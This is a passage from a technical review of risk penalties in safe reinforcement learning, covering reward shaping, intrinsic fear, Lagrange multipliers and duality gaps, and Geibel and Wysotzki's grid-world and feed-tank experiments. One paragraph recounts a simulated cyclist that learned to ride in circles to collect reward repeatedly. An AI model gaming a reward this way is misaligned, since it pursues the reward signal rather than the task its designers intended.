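The step penalties make rushing look safer, so if a designer sees too many falls and raises λ, the learned policy will favor rushing even more.

If ρ̂ is the policy's true risk and there is no discounting, the expected total charge is λ times the expected value of a quantity that equals the length of the run if it ends in an error and 0 otherwise. A fall after ten steps therefore adds ten times as much to this total as a fall after one, and a robot that is certain to fall does best to fall at once. Discounting does not solve the problem. At γ = 0.9, the careful robot's ten charges add up to 0.65λ, while a one-time penalty at the end of those ten steps reduces the expected return by only 0.035λ.

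The double counting occurs because ρ̂ estimates risk over many steps. If ρ̂ were the probability of an error on the next step only, the penalties would add up correctly, just as the chances of a fall at each step of the ledge route add up to 18.3%. If ρ̂ covers the next k steps, each error is counted up to k times.

### Charging only the change in risk

The robot can also pay for each increase in risk and get a refund for each decrease. Its reward is then

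r − λ(ρ̂(x′) − ρ̂(x))

Without discounting, the changes over a run of T steps add up to

(ρ̂(x₁) − ρ̂(x₀)) + (ρ̂(x₂) − ρ̂(x₁)) + … + (ρ̂(x_T) − ρ̂(x_{T−1})) = ρ̂(x_T) − ρ̂(x₀)

Every estimate between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last state is either an error state, with risk 1, or a harmless terminal state, with risk 0. A policy with true error probability ρ therefore has an average total penalty of λρ − λρ̂(x₀). The term λρ̂(x₀) is the same for every policy, so policies are ranked by V − λρ, as with a one-time penalty.

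Suppose ρ̂ is 10% at the start of the route to the gap. The careful robot receives no penalty for ten steps. At the gap it receives a penalty of 0.9λ if it falls and a reward of 0.1λ if it does not, which averages to 0. The rushing robot's average penalty is 0.3λ − 0.1λ = 0.2λ. The two averages differ by 0.2λ, as they should.

The estimates along the way need not be accurate for this to work, but the comparison must use the same function ρ̂ for both policies. If the designer based each policy's penalty on its own true risk, the expected penalty would be 0.1λ − 0.1λ = 0 for the careful robot and 0.3λ − 0.3λ = 0 for the rushing robot, and the incentive to be careful would disappear.

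This form is closely related to potential-based reward shaping, a way of adding rewards that help an agent learn faster. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward, where the "potential" Φ is any fixed function of the state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It also proves that no other form of addition guarantees this without further knowledge of the environment. A well-known failure prompted the work, and Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts it in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. With a potential, the cyclist gains nothing by riding a full circle, because the potential is the same at the start and the end.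 A risk penalty at every step has the reverse fault, since the agent is penalised repeatedly for a danger that has not changed.

Setting Φ = −λρ̂ gives the change-in-risk charge, with the new state's risk multiplied by γ. Discounted tasks need this factor because without it a charge of about (1 − γ)λρ̂ remains at every step. At γ = 0.99, that is 1% of the original double counting.

In episodic tasks, shaping is normally guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if the potential is 0 in every terminal state, as Bahrpeyma notes. Here the potential in an error state is −λ, because the risk there is 1. If it were set to 0 instead, a robot that had lost 0.9λ in charges on its way to the edge would get 0.9λ back when it fell, and the optimal policy would maximise the original reward and ignore the risk. The change-in-risk charge is therefore neutral shaping plus a one-time penalty of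 λ for entering an error state, and only the penalty makes the optimal policy safer.

The shaping can still make learning faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose Q table starts at the potential. For a robot with a Q table, the change-in-risk penalty is therefore equivalent to starting every entry at −λρ̂(x), which gives risky squares lower values before the robot first falls. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) add that shaping also preserves near-optimality, so a policy that is 0.1 points below the optimum without shaping is 0.1 points below it with shaping. This is useful because learned policies are seldom exactly optimal.

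All of this assumes that the estimate depends only on the state. An estimate that also depends on the action, like Q̄(x, u), can shift the values of two actions in the same state by different amounts and so change which one ranks higher. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one such case. Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential over states, actions and time, and Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the optimal policy.

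### Estimates that change during learning

A learned risk estimate changes during training. Suppose the robot enters a square with an estimated risk of 10%, and the estimate rises to 30% while it stands there. The robot loses 0.1λ on arrival and gains 0.3λ on departure, so its net gain is 0.2λ even though it has not become any safer.

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 how to avoid this. The estimate that sets the charge on arrival must also set the refund on departure, even if the agent has revised it in between:

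γΦₜ₊₁(x′) − Φₜ(x)

With this pairing, the sum telescopes again. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on their result to justify improving a potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma is more cautious, because the result covers potentials that depend on time, while a learned estimate also depends on the agent's experience. A full description of the shaped task would then have to include the agent's tables, and he argues that a guarantee for this larger task does not carry over to the original one.

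Even with correct pairing, old and new risk estimates can mix in the Q table. With λ = 10, shaping adds 10ρ̂(x) to the value of every action in a square. If the estimate rises from 10% to 30%, this offset rises from 1 point to 3. An action that the robot has just relearned then looks 2 points better than an equally good action that it has not tried since the change. The error lasts until the robot has relearned both.

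An agent that learns from stored experience may combine an old risk estimate for the state it left with a new one for the state it reached, and the shaping terms then no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma points out that recomputing both with the current estimate makes the shaping valid again for that moment, but the agent's task then changes slightly each time it revises the estimate. A one-time penalty avoids both problems because it depends on an observed error and not on an estimate.

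### Intrinsic fear

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) used a learned risk estimate to penalize their agents at every step. They wanted to stop deep Q-networks (DQNs) from forgetting catastrophes. A DQN replaces the Q table with a neural network that typically trains on a buffer of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it drop out of the buffer, the network's predictions drift, and the agent eventually repeats the mistake. They argued that a large negative reward does not help, because it leaves the buffer with the experience that contained it.

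Their solution was a second network, the fear model F, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within k steps. They called k the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the agent puts the k preceding states into a separate danger buffer, and it puts states from further back into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers of both, so it keeps seeing examples of danger even when the agent no longer gets into any. The agent then adjusts Q(x, u) towards the target

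r + max Q(x′, u′) − λF(x′)

or towards r − λ if x′ is itself a catastrophe. (The published formula leaves out the discount factor.) The factor λ rises gradually from 0 to its full value, which made training more stable.

This penalty is based on the level of risk over the next k steps, so it counts each catastrophe more than once. With k = 5, a perfect fear model would give penalties totaling about 5λ before a catastrophe, and the catastrophe itself would add another λ. Training on equal numbers of danger and safe states also inflates the scores. If only 1 in 100 states is a danger state, a state with a true 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within k steps would score about 92%.

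Lipton and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty changes the objective and proved a bound on the resulting loss in reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time, the fear term lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. The bound is useful only when the best policy is rarely in danger states. At λ = 40, which they used in one task, it guarantees nothing once ε reaches 2.5%, since 40 × 0.025 = 1 is the whole range of the reward. The ledge route would break their assumption because its high return comes from driving beside the drop.

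The task with λ = 40 was Adventure Seeker, in which a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but falls off if it goes too far. The ordinary DQN first learned a good policy but later switched to always climbing. With a fear radius of 5, all the fear agents stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, intrinsic fear also did far better than the ordinary DQN, but it needed a radius of 20. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing, because the fear model signalled danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. Replaying catastrophes more often without a fear model did no better than the ordinary DQN.

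They also tested three Atari games with k = 5 and λ = 0.5, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fear agent scored higher and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the fear agent learned to cross. In Seaquest, the fear agent scored higher but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way of playing in which trading lives for points was worthwhile.

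The Seaquest result shows that a penalty for predicted danger can improve the score without reducing the danger. The experiments do not show how much of the benefit came from the fear model, because the fear agents also received a penalty of λ at each catastrophe, which the standard DQN target does not include.

### Learned risk penalties since 2025

Researchers still subtract a learned risk estimate from the reward at every step. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate the risk ρ̂ that an action will cause a safety violation in the near future. Their agent stores r − λρ̂ as its reward and also blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. On one simulated navigation task, its average safety cost was 37, compared with 110 for PPO, a standard algorithm without safety constraints,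 but its average reward was also lower, at 5.4 compared with 11.4.

When Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 on navigation, reward and cost did not change steadily. The best compromises lay around 0.05 to 0.20, while 0.85 put more emphasis on low cost. They attribute the irregularity to the threshold, which blocks actions regardless of λ. Penalizing the same danger repeatedly could also contribute, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. They list as a limitation that the penalty and the threshold must be calibrated by hand.

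Their other application, simulated insulin dosing, is better suited to a penalty at each step. Low blood sugar does not end the run and can occur many times, so repeated penalties can correspond to separate violations. A risk estimate that looks several steps ahead would still count each violation more than once.

Other recent methods subtract the risk from quantities other than the reward. In *Learning From Failures* (2026), the agent subtracts λ times a learned risk from the score of each candidate action, so the reward is unchanged, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm. The rest of the score measures how far the action is from remembered failures, rather than a return. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses a criterion closer to Geibel and Wysotzki's: the policy's return minus p times its discounted risk, plus a bonus for varied behaviour. A large enough p gives the same solutions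 as a strict safety constraint if the bonus is left out, and brings the policy within any chosen tolerance of full safety if it is included.

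## The weight as a Lagrange multiplier

In Geibel and Wysotzki's method, the user sets a risk limit ω, but the agent maximises ξV − ρ, which does not contain ω. A Lagrange multiplier links the two. This standard tool of constrained optimisation replaces a limit on a quantity with a penalty proportional to that quantity.

### The price of risk

Take a single starting state, so that every policy π has one value V and one risk ρ. The problem is to maximise V subject to ρ ≤ ω, and its Lagrangian is

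L(π, λ) = V − λ(ρ − ω)

where the multiplier λ is zero or positive. A policy that exceeds the limit loses λ times the excess, and a policy that stays below it gains λ times the slack. For a fixed λ, the term λω adds the same amount to every policy's score, so the policies with the highest L are those with the highest V − λρ. Multiplying by ξ = 1/λ turns this into ξV − ρ without changing the ranking, so the two criteria select the same policies. At ξ = 0 the price of risk is infinitely high, and at λ = 0, where the agent ignores the risk, ξ is infinitely large. The argument uses only the totals V and ρ, so it also holds when their discount factors differ.

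Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of three speeds at the start of each run and keeps it throughout. Each speed is then a deterministic policy. The risk limit is 7%.

| Speed | Value V | Risk ρ | V − λρ at λ = 100 | V − λρ at λ = 66.7 | V − λρ at λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 1% | 3.0 | 3.33 | 3.6 |
| Medium | 6 | 6% | 0.0 | 2.00 | 3.6 |
| Fast | 10 | 10% | 0.0 | 3.33 | 6.0 |

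Driving slowly instead of fast lowers the value by 6 points and the risk by 9 percentage points, a loss of about 0.67 points per percentage point, or 66.7 points per unit of probability. The multiplier λ is the most value the robot will give up per unit reduction in risk. At λ = 100, it will give up as much as 1 point per percentage point, so it drives slowly. At λ = 40, it will give up at most 0.4 points, so it drives fast.

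This correspondence is exact only for a single limit. If the risk must stay below ω in each of 25 starting states, the problem has 25 constraints, and the full Lagrangian has a separate multiplier for each. Geibel and Wysotzki use one weight for all starting states, which leaves only one number to search for but means the agent can't penalize risk more heavily in one starting state than in another.

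### Why a search over the weight works

When ξ rises, neither the value nor the risk of the optimal policy can fall. To prove this, let π₁ be optimal at ξ₁ and π₂ at a larger weight ξ₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

ξ₁V₁ − ρ₁ ≥ ξ₁V₂ − ρ₂

ξ₂V₂ − ρ₂ ≥ ξ₂V₁ − ρ₁

Adding the two lines cancels the risks and gives (ξ₂ − ξ₁)(V₂ − V₁) ≥ 0, so V₂ ≥ V₁. The first line rearranges to ρ₂ − ρ₁ ≥ ξ₁(V₂ − V₁), and the right-hand side is not negative, so ρ₂ ≥ ρ₁.

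Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved the same result for processes that run forever, such as computer networks, where reward and cost are long-run averages. As λ rises in their model, neither the reward nor the cost of the optimal policy can rise.

Because of this result, the upward sweep can stop at the first weight that breaks the limit, since every larger weight has at least as high a risk. The result also allows a faster search by bisection. If the limit holds at ξ = 0 and fails at ξ = 1, the agent tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Ten rounds narrow the range to about 0.001, while a sweep in steps of 0.001 could take 1,000 rounds. However, the sweep gains more from reusing the previous round's tables because its steps are smaller.

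The proof assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy at each weight. If the agent only comes within δ of the best weighted score, each of the two inequalities can fail by up to δ, and the value can drop by as much as 2δ/(ξ₂ − ξ₁) from one weight to the next. With δ = 0.001, the largest possible drop is 0.2 points for steps of 0.01 and 2 points for steps of 0.001. A finer sweep can therefore produce a more erratic series of policies unless the agent also learns each policy more precisely.

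### A policy that no weight selects

The robot's medium speed is worth 2 points more than the slow speed, and its 6% risk is within the limit. But no weight makes the robot choose it. Medium scores higher than slow only if 2ξ > 0.05, or ξ > 0.025, and higher than fast only if 4ξ < 0.04, or ξ < 0.01. The robot switches directly from slow to fast at ξ = 0.015, or λ ≈ 66.7, where the 6 extra points of value offset the 9 extra percentage points of risk.

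As ξ increases in steps of 0.002, the robot stays at the slow speed up to ξ = 0.014. At 0.016 the robot drives fast and its risk of 10% exceeds the limit, so the algorithm returns the slow policy, which has a value of 4. Smaller steps and bisection give the same result.

If we plot each policy as a point, with its risk on the horizontal axis and its value on the vertical axis, all points with the same score V − λρ lie on a line with slope λ. The best policy for a given λ is on the highest such line that touches a point. This policy is always a corner of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. The medium policy lies inside the hull, because its value is only 6, while the line from the slow policy to the fast one has a height of 7.33 at the same risk of 6%. No λ therefore selects it. If its value were 8, it would be the best policy for any λ between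 50 and 80.

The medium policy is still on the Pareto frontier of the three, because neither of the others has both a higher value and a lower risk. Whatever the weight, a weighted sum can single out only frontier policies that are also corners of the convex hull.

### Randomising between two policies

As with the ledge and middle routes, a robot that draws its speed at random can do better within the limit than one with a fixed speed. If it drives fast on two runs out of three and slowly on the third, its expected value is ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 4 = 8. Its risk is ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 1% = 7%, exactly the limit. By changing the proportions, the robot can reach every point on the line between the slow and the fast policy, so randomising closes the gap that the weighted sum leaves. For a general limit, the share of fast runs is

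q = (ω − ρ_slow) / (ρ_fast − ρ_slow)

The sweep has already learned both policies by the time it stops, so an implementation could add this step with almost no further learning.

Randomising helps most when the risky policy only just exceeds the limit. At a limit of 9.9%, the sweep still returns a policy worth 4, while the best mix is worth 9.93. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an even simpler example with two states, where only the first step counts. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the main reward and takes 1 from a second reward whose expected total must not be negative. In the right state, the agent earns 1 of each reward. If 51% of runs start on the left, always moving breaks the constraint by 0.02, and never moving earns a main reward of only 0.49. An agent that stays in about 4% of the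 runs that start on the left meets the constraint and earns 0.98. Requiring a deterministic policy can therefore reduce the expected reward by almost the entire difference between the best and the worst policy.

In other tasks the agent could toss the coin at every step instead of once per run, but then its value and risk are no longer weighted averages of those of the two policies. A robot can safely pass a pillar on the left or the right, but if it keeps switching between the two plans, it may drive straight into the pillar. Beutler and Ross warn against this mistake in a footnote. Their theorem avoids it by mixing two policies that both choose optimal actions for the same λ in every state. Any step-by-step mix of them is also optimal for that λ. The mix's cost changes continuously with the bias of the coin, so some bias meets the limit exactly.

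Even so, Geibel and Wysotzki restricted their search to deterministic policies, for efficiency and to keep the agent's behaviour predictable. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that it is hard to get people to accept randomisation in applications such as self-driving cars, because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. For the delivery robot, the best deterministic policy scores 2 points lower than the mix, and the policy the sweep returns scores 4 points lower.

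Searching directly for deterministic policies can be very hard. The blog post proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard. The proof starts from a map of N towns joined by one-way roads. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town, and rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step. A tour that visits every town exactly once before returning home has a return of 1/(1 − γᴺ), and no other deterministic policy has the same return. An upper and a lower bound can force the return to equal this number, so a fast feasibility check would also quickly decide whether such a tour exists, which is a classic hard problem. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk limit is easier to check, because the first round of the sweep shows whether any policy can meet it.

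### The duality gap

The Lagrangian also gives an upper bound on what any feasible policy can achieve. Let d(λ) be the highest value of L for a given λ. For the three speeds and a limit of 7%,

d(λ) = max(4 + 0.06λ, 6 + 0.01λ, 10 − 0.03λ)

A feasible policy has ρ ≤ ω, so its L is at least as high as its V. Since d(λ) is at least as high as L, no feasible policy can be worth more than d(λ), whatever λ is. The tightest bound is the minimum of d, which is 8. It occurs where 4 + 0.06λ = 10 − 0.03λ, at λ ≈ 66.7.

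The duality gap is the difference between this bound and the best feasible value. Among the three deterministic policies, the best feasible value is 6, so the gap is 2. If the robot may randomise, the best feasible value is 8 and the gap is 0.

The best multiplier is also the rate at which the best value rises as the limit is relaxed. Relaxing the limit from 7% to 8% lets the robot drive fast more often and raises its best value by 0.67, from 8 to 8.67. Once the limit exceeds 10%, the robot can always drive fast, so the best multiplier is 0 and relaxing the limit further gains nothing. If the limit is below 1%, no speed is feasible, and d(λ) decreases without bound as λ grows.

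This result holds for far more than three policies. In a discounted problem, a policy's occupation measure is the share of time the agent spends on each pair of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Value and cost are weighted sums of these shares. For problems with finitely many states, Altman characterises the shares that policies can achieve. This turns the constrained problem into a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. He then uses a Lagrangian to derive the dual of this program.

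The achievable shares form a convex body with flat sides, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A limit on the cost cuts through this body. The best remaining point is either an original corner or a point where the cut crosses an edge, and an edge joins two deterministic policies that differ in only one state. This geometry explains Feinberg and Shwartz's one-state theorem in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, which extends to at most M extra actions for M constraints. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves similarly that, for long-run averages, K constraints never require randomising in more than K states.

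Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is also zero with continuous states and actions, under four conditions:

- The rewards are bounded.
- The discount factor is below 1.
- The agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, that depends only on the present state.
- At least one policy meets the limits with something to spare, which is known as Slater's condition.

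The proof by Paternain and colleagues relies on the best achievable value being a concave function of the limit, meaning that the function never lies below a straight line between two of its points. It is concave because mixing the occupation measures of two policies gives the average of their values at the average of their costs. For the robot with three deterministic speeds, the function is a staircase with steps at 1%, 6% and 10%, which is not concave, so the proof does not apply. When the proof applies, varying the weights traces out the same Pareto frontier as varying the limits. They add that there is no simple way to tell which weight corresponds to which limit.

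Slater's condition excludes limits equal to the lowest achievable cost. Beutler and Ross mention cases in which no finite multiplier is high enough to enforce such a limit. These cases require infinitely many actions. With only three speeds and a limit of exactly 1%, any λ above 66.7 still selects the slow speed.

A neural network can represent only some policies, which may reopen the gap. If the network can approximate every policy to within ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ). They tested this in a grid world where the agent had to avoid a short but unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap practically vanished when they found the best policy for each λ exactly, but it grew when they made the policy coarser by forcing it to treat groups of squares alike. The agent could not learn a successful policy with the coarsest version.

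They also point out that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance, so they do not meet the condition. If the robot's speed were continuous, such a network could not represent a policy that drives fast on two runs out of three and slowly on the third. It could only spread its choices around some average speed, and in the example the intermediate speeds perform poorly.

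These guarantees do not cover Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm directly, because it considers only deterministic policies. Their risk is also undiscounted, but this is less of an obstacle. Altman (1998) extended the Lagrangian approach to undiscounted totals in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* and found no duality gap under suitable conditions. In *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013) showed under some technical assumptions that an optimal randomised stationary policy exists if the linear program for such totals has an optimal solution.

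Uncertainty about the environment can create a duality gap even for randomised policies. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must plan for the worst transition probabilities within some range. The gap in this example is positive but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

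### Why the best multiplier does not determine the policy

Even with a zero duality gap, finding the best multiplier and then running ordinary Q-learning may not produce a policy that meets the limit. For the robot, the best multiplier is 66.7, at which the slow policy, the fast policy and every mix of the two have the same score. An agent that maximises V − λρ may therefore return the fast policy, which breaks the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki's tie-break would select this policy because it has the higher value. Raising λ slightly makes the robot drive slowly on every run, and lowering it slightly makes the robot drive fast on every run.

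Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this problem is common. They prove that every solution of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier. However, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian need not solve the constrained problem. With fixed multipliers, maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the constrained problem has only randomised solutions, that deterministic policy cannot solve it.

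*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which an agent moves between three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in the remaining one. The best multipliers are both 1, and at these values the agent earns the same reward wherever it is. Every policy then maximizes the reward, including one that violates the constraints by never leaving the first region, so the multipliers don't determine what the agent should do. The paper compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well on average, but a player who always chooses rock will lose once the opponent adapts.

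Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by continuing to adjust the multipliers after training. Their agent learns a policy for every value of the multipliers and switches between these policies as the values change. Suppose the robot's λ changes after each run in proportion to ρ − ω. A fast run raises λ by 0.03 units and a slow run lowers it by 0.06, so over time the robot makes two fast runs for every slow one, which is the optimal mix. In their simulation with three regions, the agent spent the required third of its time in the first region on average, although no single policy it used met the requirement. The guarantee covers only the whole sequence of runs, so a designer who stops the adjustment and keeps the latest policy gets a robot that always drives slowly or always drives fast.

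### Geibel's comparison of four methods

How much a weighted sum loses in practice depends on the task. In his 2006 paper, Geibel tested this on 20 randomly generated MDPs with 2 to 50 states and 2 to 4 actions. He drew the rewards at random between 0 and 5 and set the costs so that actions with high rewards tended to be expensive. He compared four methods:

- linear programming, which needs a known model and can return randomised policies
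- Q-learning on a weighted sum of reward and cost
- Q-learning with the accumulated cost as part of the state and a penalty for exceeding the threshold
- a recursive version of the constraint, based on the work of Gabor and colleagues.

Each method has a parameter that shifts the balance between reward and cost. Geibel varied it and plotted the expected return against the probability that the total cost of a run exceeded the threshold. He showed the curves for five of the 20 problems and described them as representative. Weighting did about as well as linear programming. He called this "a very surprising result", since only linear programming could randomise, but he found on inspection that its policies very rarely randomised. The method that included the accumulated cost in the state did much worse because it had far more states to learn about. The recursive method was less stable than weighting.

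This is encouraging for Geibel and Wysotzki's approach, but the rarity of randomisation is weak evidence that it makes little difference. With one limit on the expected cost, some optimal policy is guaranteed to randomise in at most one state, so in a problem with 31 states it is deterministic in at least 30. The robot with three speeds also randomises only once per run, yet it gains 4 points over the policy that the sweep returns.

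The similar curves are better evidence, though a loss at a particular limit may not show in them. For the robot, weighting finds only the slow and the fast policy, with none between them, but a straight line joining the two on a plot would still match the linear program's curve exactly. Geibel also compared the curves by eye and gave no figures for the difference.

The random problems may also have favoured weighting. One of the five he showed has 12 states and 3 actions, which allows 3¹², or 531,441, deterministic policies. With that many, neighbouring corners of the convex hull are likely to be close together, so a user who has to settle for the nearest feasible corner loses little. If a robot can choose between only two routes around a hazard, the gap between them can be large. Geibel notes that one can construct problems by hand in which linear programming does better than weighting.

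## What the original experiments found

Geibel and Wysotzki tested their algorithm on two simulated tasks. The first is a small grid world, where the agent can store its estimates in tables. The second is controlling a feed tank in a distillation plant, where the liquid level varies continuously and the agent uses neural networks instead. The tank is the more informative test because process engineers had already solved a version of the problem with other methods.

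### The grid world

The grid has 6 × 6 squares, labelled (column, row). The 11 squares in column 1 and row 1 are all error states. There are two goals, one at (2, 2), beside the error states, and one at (6, 6), in the corner farthest from them. The agent moves up, down, left or right, but on 21% of its moves it slips in one of the other three directions. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9 for the reward and 1 for the risk. The risk limit of 13% applies to all 25 squares outside the error states.

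At ξ = 0 the agent ignores the reward but still heads for the goals, because reaching one ends the risk of entering an error state. From (3, 3), it heads for the goal six moves away rather than the one two moves away. This keeps it away from the error states, but the four extra steps of discounting reduce the reward by about a third. Under this minimum-risk policy, the risk from each of the 25 squares is within the limit, and the mean value of the squares is 0.442.

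A policy that maximises the value alone reaches 0.46. It exceeds the limit in only two squares, (5, 2) and (2, 5), both next to the error states. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that keeps all 25 squares within the limit and lies between the other two.

The safest policy is worth only 0.018 points, or 4%, less than the most valuable one. The agent would lose the same amount by reaching its goal less than half a step later. The gap is small because an agent that enters an error state forfeits the goal, so it has a reason to avoid error states even if it ignores risk. The experiment confirms that the search can stop at a feasible policy, but almost any cautious policy would have scored nearly as well.

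Learning could have oscillated here because the two discount factors differ, but it stabilised. Geibel and Wysotzki attribute this to the learning rate, which falls towards zero. A falling rate can also reduce oscillation between two policies without finding the better one, so getting the same result with discounted risk is stronger evidence for the policy than the stability is.

### The feed tank

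A distillation column that separates a mixture of two liquids works best on a steady feed, but its supply comes from other plants and varies. Li (2008), in *Chance Constrained Process Optimization and Control under Uncertainty*, explains that the flow is small at night and at weekends and large on normal working days. A tank in front of the column evens out the flow. If the tank gets too full, the operators need extra vessels, and if it gets too empty, they have to run the column with recycled liquid.

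The controller sets the outflow from the tank at each of 16 time steps, choosing among 21 values between 0.55 and 1.05. The ideal outflow is 0.8. The level starts at 0.4, has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75, and changes by

new level = old level + 0.1 × (inflow − outflow)

The average inflow begins at 1.8, drops to 0.2 after the midpoint and recovers to 1.2 at the end. The inflow varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.05. Neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.95, so a run that starts with a high inflow tends to keep it for a while.

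If the controller always chose 0.8, the level on an average run would climb to 0.74 after four steps, just under the upper limit, and sink to 0.32 after fourteen. But the deviations add up from step to step. Given the distribution above, the level would be too high after four steps on about 30% of runs and too low after fourteen on about 13%. To avoid this, the controller has to let out more than 0.8 when the tank is filling and less when it is draining.

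The reward at each step is minus the squared difference between the outflow and 0.8. For example, four steps at 0.9 lower the return by 0.04. The return measures how smoothly the column runs and includes no penalty for an overflow.

The level limits enter through a chance constraint, a requirement that must hold with a stated probability p. Here the level must stay within its limits at all 16 steps with probability p or more. In *Process Optimization and Control under Chance Constraints*, Li, Wendt and colleagues call this a joint constraint, as opposed to a set of single constraints, one for each requirement. If single constraints kept the level within its limits with 99% probability at each step, and the steps were independent, the level would still break a limit on 15% of runs.

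Geibel and Wysotzki treat every violation as an error state that ends the run, so the risk is the probability of any violation in the 16 steps. For a required safety probability p, the risk limit is ω = 1 − p, so 90% safety means a risk limit of 10%. The limit applies only to the single starting state. Because a run has a fixed maximum length, neither the return nor the risk needs a discount, which avoids the problem of unequal discount factors. However, the experiments use neural networks, and Q-learning with such networks has no general guarantee of convergence.

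### What the controller has to know

In the engineers' version of the problem, the solution is a schedule of 16 outflows that the operators fix before the run starts. An agent learning such a schedule needs to know more than the time step to learn the risk properly.

If the state is only the time step, the task is no longer an MDP, because the risk also depends on the level. After three steps of an average run, the level is 0.745 if the agent has let out 0.55 each time, and the next inflow will almost certainly push it over the limit, even at the largest outflow. If the agent has let out 1.05 each time, the level is 0.595 and there is no immediate danger. An agent that observes only the time step would have one risk estimate for both situations. This estimate would be an average over the agent's earlier actions, and it would shift whenever the agent changed its behaviour.

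There are two ways to repair this. The agent can observe the tank level along with the time, which gives a feedback controller that reacts to the inflow so far. It can also remember all its past actions. From these it can estimate roughly where the level should be, but it learns nothing about the inflow on this particular run, so the result is still a fixed schedule. By the last step, the agent also has 15 past outflows to take into account, far too many for a table.

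Geibel and Wysotzki used multilayer perceptrons, the standard type of neural network, for this large space of action histories. They used radial basis function networks for the controller that observes the level, because these learned faster and more reliably in their trials. Such networks form an estimate by combining many bump-shaped functions, each covering a small region of the input.

The time and the level together omit relevant information because the inflows are correlated. A level that has just risen more than usual indicates a high inflow that will probably continue. When Geibel and Wysotzki added the two previous levels to the state, the weighted score improved at many values of ξ. Adding only one previous level improved it less. They expected further gains from the full history but noted that each additional number makes the networks harder to train.

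### The comparison with Li and colleagues

Li, Wendt and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal operation of distillation processes under uncertain inflows*, had used numerical optimisation to compute a fixed schedule for this tank. Their method requires the tank's equations, which must be linear, and the distribution of the inflow, which must be Gaussian, whereas the learning agent needs only sample runs.

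Geibel and Wysotzki trained each of their two controllers ten times for each safety level and tested each trained controller on 1,000 runs. The figures below are the total squared deviations from the ideal outflow, so lower figures are better. The standard deviation over the ten trainings is in brackets.

| Controller | Safety 80% | Safety 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule of Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
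| Learned, observes the tank level | 0.00758 (0.0019) | 0.02 (0.0048) |
| Learned, remembers only its own actions | 0.0104 (0.0003) | 0.0622 (0.0047) |

When the learned controller could observe the tank level, it deviated 38% less than the engineers' schedule at 80% safety and 59% less at 90%. Without that observation, the learned schedule was 15% better than the engineers' at 80% safety and 29% worse at 90%.

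Most of the large advantage probably comes from feedback rather than the learning algorithm. A fixed schedule has to guard against both high and low inflow on every run. It lets out extra liquid early in case the tank overflows and holds liquid back later in case the tank runs low, and both corrections count against its performance each time. A controller that observes the level can make each correction only when it is needed. If the inflow is high, it opens the valve early and then has little need to hold liquid back, because the tank is still fairly full.

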